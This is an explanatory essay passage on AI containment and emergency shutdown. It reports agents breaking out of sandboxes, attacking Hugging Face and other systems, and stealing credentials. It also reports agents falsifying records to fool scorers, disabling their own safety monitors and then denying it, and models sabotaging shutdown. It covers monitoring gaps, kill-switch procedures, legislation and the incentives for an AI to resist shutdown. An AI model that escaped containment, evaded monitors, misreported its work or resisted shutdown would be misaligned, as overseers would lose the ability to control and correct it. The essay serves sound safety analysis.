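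But people also failed in most of these cases. On-call staff at OpenAI advised against stopping the test in June. In September, confused staff took more than two hours to stop an agent that monitoring had caught within 15 minutes. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was connected to the internet. AISI admits it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

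Automated safeguards also worked better than the "last firewall" idea suggests. AISI's staff could stop their runs within an hour only because software had alerted them. PyPI's software removed the malicious package in about an hour, long before anyone at Anthropic learned of it. Even the filters that eventually failed had first blocked the agents' more obvious attempts. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had already broken out of the inner part of its sandbox, and it got out only by going through the package service.

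In AISI's test and in OpenAI's September incident, software detected the problem and a person then stopped it. This division of labour makes sense given the experiments on vigilance, since software's performance doesn't decline after 20 minutes of monitoring as a person's does. The weak point was the step in between, when someone had to decide whether an alert was serious. AISI's staff decided within minutes, while OpenAI's staff took hours in September and made the wrong decision in June. The September delay came even though OpenAI's August report had set out a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

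People also hear about only some of these events, which distorts the comparison. Suppose 100 maintainers and 100 sandboxes each face a malicious agent, and 80 of each stop it. The 80 maintainers who reject the agent's code may complain in public, while the 20 who approve it don't know anything has happened. The 80 sandboxes that work leave only blocked requests in a log nobody reads, while investigators write long reports about the 20 that fail. The public would then hear about 80 maintainers who succeeded and 20 sandboxes that failed, even though both were equally reliable.

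This distortion affects AISI's case less than most. Its staff examined all 122 runs after the alert, so they would probably have found the malicious code whether or not the maintainer had approved it. Anthropic also searched all its relevant runs instead of waiting for a complaint. But both organisations investigated their own tests. Each has said it is arranging an independent review by METR.

The organisations were also testing models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI says its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. If so, the same models are less dangerous in ordinary use than the incidents suggest. The incidents are still relevant to containment, because a laboratory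 has to contain a new model before it knows which safeguards the model needs.

### Agents that made mistakes

None of these systems was close to superintelligent, and their mistakes helped people catch them. The agent at AISI drew attention to itself by using an anonymity network. The agents at OpenAI used the package service so heavily that it crashed, which led responders to discover the takeover, whereas a more careful attacker would have kept the service running. The agents also left behind tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and they misunderstood the scorer they were trying to beat. Mythos 5 had good reasons to think it was on the real internet but dismissed them.

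The agents made little effort to hide their actions from people. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified some of these records in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and their stated reasoning didn't mention deceiving humans. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. AISI's agent did try to hide what it had done, but only after someone challenged it.

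These incidents provide almost no evidence about how well people would detect an AI that was trying to hide from them. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which the agents often described their cheating openly. A superintelligence that expected people to read its reasoning might not put its plans there.

The capability gap was also small or even reversed in the skills that decided some of these contests. The maintainer presumably knew the project better than the agent did, and Hugging Face's engineers knew their own systems and could shut off access to them. Their success is weak evidence of how people would fare against an attacker that understands what they are defending better than they do.

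### Incidents that went unnoticed

The known incidents are probably a small share of the total. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies before it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and it wants companies to log such events systematically. Anthropic's three incidents would have stayed unknown if OpenAI's announcement hadn't prompted a search. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October. Some of these cases may have been minor, but a thorough search can add many to the handful that first made the news.

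OpenAI also tested its barriers during the pause that followed the September incident. It had teams of its own agents try to escape from its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used configuration mistakes and previously unknown flaws to break out of their sandboxes, spread to other systems and get onto the internet. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also exchanged messages. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

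This was a better test than waiting for the next accident, because OpenAI chose attackers about as capable as the systems it wanted to contain. But the method can't show that a barrier would hold against a much more capable system. If agents find five flaws and then no more, they may have found every flaw or only the ones within their ability.

OpenAI says that in the exercise it did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. A route that takes more skill to exploit could still exist, and a superintelligence would be better able to use it.

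On 22 October, two other evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. If an agent had used the monitoring weakness before they found it, the monitoring that caught the September agent in 15 minutes might not have recorded anything to investigate.

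## The emergency stop in company procedures and law

An emergency stop, often called a kill switch, is a mechanism or procedure for halting an AI system quickly. In September, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop an agent that software had detected within 15 minutes. Since July, companies and legislators have been writing rules for how an emergency stop should work. These rules show what institutions expect of an operator, but they are weak evidence of what an operator can do, because most of the rules have never been tested in a real emergency.

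### The steps of a stop

An emergency stop takes five steps. A person or a program has to notice the problem. Somebody has to decide that it justifies a stop, and have the authority to order one. The operator then has to cut off every running copy of the system, and confirm that it has stopped. All five steps have to succeed, so if each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the stop would work only about 77% of the time.

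An agent can avoid detection by weakening its monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work in October. One agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the models were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring.

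Monitors that stay on also miss things. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. With an even chance of catching the attack in each test, it would have had a 96% chance of catching all 40 at least once. It therefore missed some attacks consistently, and running the same monitor again would not fix this.

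Deciding can take longer than noticing. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives the times (in UTC) for 19 July, when agents were also attacking the company's own systems:

- **12:03:** Monitoring raises an alert about unusual use of internal accounts.
- **14:43:** Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
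- **15:59:** Agents take full control of a machine underneath their isolated environment.
- **16:48:** An agent creates an administrator account.
- **17:37:** Responders begin to stop the test runs.
- **00:55 the next day:** Responders delete the administrator account.

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. By then, the agents had credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

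The person who sees the danger may not have the authority to order a stop. Many companies buy software that contains somebody else's AI model. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut the model down. Each could reasonably wait for the other. Even within one company, an on-call engineer may hesitate to halt an expensive training run without a manager's approval.

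Cutting off an agent is harder than closing a program. The model that chooses its actions usually runs on a remote server, while separate software carries out those actions and may have started other programs. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in August saying that an emergency control may have to restrict network access and break the link between agents and the servers running their models, instead of only ending the agents' own processes. Without that link, any copies the operator has overlooked can't get new decisions from the model.

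But instructions that the agent has already sent may still take effect. In the article's example, stopping an agent doesn't cancel a payment it has already told a bank to make. Stopping an agent also doesn't remove files it has stored, which other agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier attacking agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

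An operator who checks only whether the agent still appears active could miss all of this. OpenAI found another copy of the model six days after its staff had reported a complete shutdown. Few organisations seem to have practised this step. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

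### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new version on 18 August:

1. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
2. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors bring up something concerning.
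3. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the monitors work in layers. Detectors first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first check for further review, which may reveal what that check misses. Activity from its most advanced training runs goes straight to the reviewing model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

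OpenAI is moving towards having the reviewing model check those training runs at least every 30 minutes. Even if everybody meets the targets, an agent could misbehave for up to 90 minutes: 30 before a check, 30 before the alert and 30 before the pause. In July, agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a pause within 90 minutes would probably have been soon enough. For an AI that thought as fast as Vinge's prisoner, 90 minutes would be equivalent to about 170 years.

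Meeting the targets is also harder than writing them. In September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for hours, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### Why the default matters

In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue because they decided they had no reason to stop it. The new rule requires them to stop a test unless they have a reason to continue. This change matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is half an hour into an incident.

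Suppose 10 out of 100 severe alerts are real. Within 30 minutes, staff recognise 4 of the real ones and are unsure about the other 6. They correctly dismiss 72 of the 90 false alarms and are unsure about 18. If they let the run continue whenever they are unsure, they stop only 4 of the 10 real incidents. Pausing whenever they are unsure would stop all 10 but also interrupt 18 harmless runs, which is three unnecessary pauses for each extra incident stopped. Pausing is better if a real incident does more than three times as much damage as an unnecessary pause, which seems very likely when agents are breaking into other companies.

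A default also helps against persuasion, because an agent that wants to keep running must now convince the staff that the alarm is definitely false rather than just raise doubts about it. An AI with a convincing innocent explanation could still succeed. The rule also depends on staff knowing when they are unsure. The staff who let the June test continue might have called that alert a false alarm under the new rule too.

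Under the rule as OpenAI described it in August, the default was an instruction to people, so the agent would keep running if nobody answered the page. A train driver's "dead man's handle" avoids this problem because the train brakes automatically when the driver lets go. OpenAI said it was working on a similar mechanism that would end its evaluations if the people paged did not respond within a short time.

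### When no person has to press the button

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company evidently doesn't expect people to react fast enough in the worst cases, which counts against the hope that a person could be the last barrier.

People would still choose what triggers a shutdown, investigate afterwards and decide whether the system may run again. The person who approves a restart would in effect be a gatekeeper, but would have more time than an operator does during an incident and could consult colleagues while the AI can't talk to anyone.

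The automatic shutdown can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September. If people remain as a backup, they need to know exactly when to take over. They would also get little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic stops mainly for accidents. If interactions among many AI systems spiral out of control, a circuit breaker can separate the systems, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. But an AI that is deliberately resisting control could learn what triggers the breaker and stay just below that level. For this case, Gruetzemacher proposes planned, authorised escalation, which starts with closer monitoring and isolation and may end with shutting down power supplies. He also warns against lifting these measures before removing the threat, because the AI might have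 hidden dormant copies of itself that start again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, stop them from producing output, and cut off access for individual users or all users.

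It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to limit or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines this as any of the following, outside structured testing:

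- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill is most detailed on authority and confirmation. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would have to confirm its compliance, which the government would then check through an audit, inspection or similar review. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

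Speed is the weaker part, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The government might hear sooner from a victim, just as OpenAI first learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But if it waited for the company's report, the order could come two weeks after the agents had finished.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill describes red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's servers. But the bill still wouldn't cover an unreleased model, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Unreleased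 models, which laboratories know least about, could therefore lack a legally required stop.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress didn't, he would have to introduce it again.

### Other measures in the United States and Britain

The table lists other responses from 2026. ITPro reports on the three American bills, Gulf News on the Californian order, and Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) on the British decision.

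| Measure | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards and guidance for controlling AI agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | An "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems | Senators blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | A separate bill from Republican Tom Kean Jr, who wants humans to stay in control of complex AI | Introduced on 24 September |
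| Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order (California) | Experts will recommend measures such as emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, with independent checks that they work | Asks for recommendations and doesn't itself create a shutoff |
| UK government decision | The government rejected calls for a kill switch | Reported on 14 September |

None of the American bills appears to have become law by December 2026. A bill that passes Congress may still need the support of President Trump, who has urged the industry to police itself.

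Hale's title refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which points to a limit on any national switch. A British minister could order a company to stop serving British users, but could not easily shut down a data centre in Texas. The NCSC's more modest advice doesn't need a law. Besides the emergency controls, the NCSC recommends giving agents access only to what their tasks require, using several layers of protection and watching for attempts to gain wider access.

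### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, reject their output and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

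The article also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the check does not depend on one person.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

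Article 14 would probably not have helped in July even if it had applied by then. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. It also relies on an overseer who understands the system well enough to know when to stop it, which is the ability people would be most likely to lack with a superintelligence.

### Should governments require a stop?

Supporters of a mandatory stop argue that AI systems increasingly act in the world instead of only answering questions. Lieu wants companies to have a working switch and the government to have clear authority to order its use. A company may hesitate to stop a profitable system while its rivals keep theirs running, and a legal order removes that choice. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a requirement would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of each vendor's assurances. He doesn't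 expect a switch to make AI secure by itself.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the case against the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to do only the minimum the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The bill's 15-day reporting deadline supports his doubt about speed. His concern about minimal compliance is a reason to set a demanding standard, such as regular drills in which a company has to find and stop every copy of a system.

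Other critics doubt that anyone can switch AI off. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that you would have to find all of it first. This is a strong objection to a switch for all AI, but it matters less for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require each company to stop only its own systems. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped the agents attacking Hugging Face.

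The bill can't solve the problem of copies outside a company's control. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A dangerous AI might also copy its own weights elsewhere. The copy would then keep running even if the developer shut down its own data centres. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid licence to work, so that withdrawing the licence would also stop copies in other people's hands. According to Axios, the think tank says that existing versions of this technology would need protection against sophisticated attackers, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate.

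Dependence on AI is another obstacle, and it will probably grow. Suppose shutting down a widely used model would certainly cost businesses $1 billion, while letting it run carries a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected cost of letting it run is $500 million, so an operator who compares only these figures will leave it on. If the businesses had backups that reduced the cost of a shutdown to $100 million, the same operator would stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know their societies can cope with it.

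The usefulness dilemma also applies to the emergency stop. The more people rely on an AI, the more disruption stopping it causes, and the more certain they will want to be before they do. An AI could therefore make a shutdown less likely by making itself indispensable, without touching the switch.

### Why an AI might prevent its own shutdown

An AI can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, because they usually can't achieve the goal if they stop running.

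Suppose an agent scores 100 points if it finishes a task and nothing if somebody stops it first. If there is a 10% chance of a shutdown, its expected score is 90. If disabling the switch always works and the effort subtracts one point, its expected score is 99, so an agent that only maximizes its expected score will disable the switch.

The result changes if people end the task, leaving the agent with nothing, whenever they catch it tampering with the switch. Disabling the switch is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 9%. An agent that expects to be caught half the time will leave the switch alone, but a more capable agent with the same goal may expect to be caught only 1% of the time and disable it. A weak system's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

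Experiments offer some support for this argument. Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models prevented their own shutdown after being told to allow it. When the researchers asked why, the models often admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. This fits the argument, but some models gave false accounts of what they had done, so their explanations aren't reliable. Training may also have given the models a habit of finishing tasks that involves no reasoning about shutdown.

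*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, looks for a way to remove the incentive. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person interrupts the robot and brings it in. If the robot judges each job by how much it actually earns, the interruptions make going outside look worse than it is. Suppose it earns 10 points outside, 6 inside and nothing when a person interrupts it. If it rains half the time, going outside earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns from the interruptions to stay inside. Another robot might learn to avoid the person instead.

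Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though interruptions will never happen. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, can do this. After each action, a Q-learning agent updates its estimate of the action's value roughly as follows:

new estimate = immediate reward + discounted value of the *best* next action

Interrupting the robot changes its next action, but the formula uses the best available action instead of the one the robot was forced to take. The robot therefore still learns that going outside is worth 10 points. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions do affect what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify Sarsa to prevent this.

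Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires that the agent still get enough uninterrupted experience to learn from, and its guarantee applies only in the long run. It therefore doesn't rule out resistance while the agent is learning, when a single successful escape might be enough. They also left open whether all learning methods, including policy search, can be made safely interruptible. Policy search includes many of the methods companies now use to train language models.

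The best-known limitation is that an agent indifferent to interruption has no reason to protect the switch either. Under an earlier idea of Armstrong's, the agent in the points example would receive 100 points whether it finished the task or somebody shut it down. It would gain nothing by giving up a point to disable the switch, but it also wouldn't give up a point to repair a broken switch or warn anyone. It would have no reason to include a switch in a new program it wrote to help with the task. If the quickest way to finish involved deleting the code that connects the switch, it might delete that code without any wish to avoid being stopped. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor while copying code may have done something similar, and the operator would have been just as unable to see the next problem as if the agent had meant to escape monitoring.
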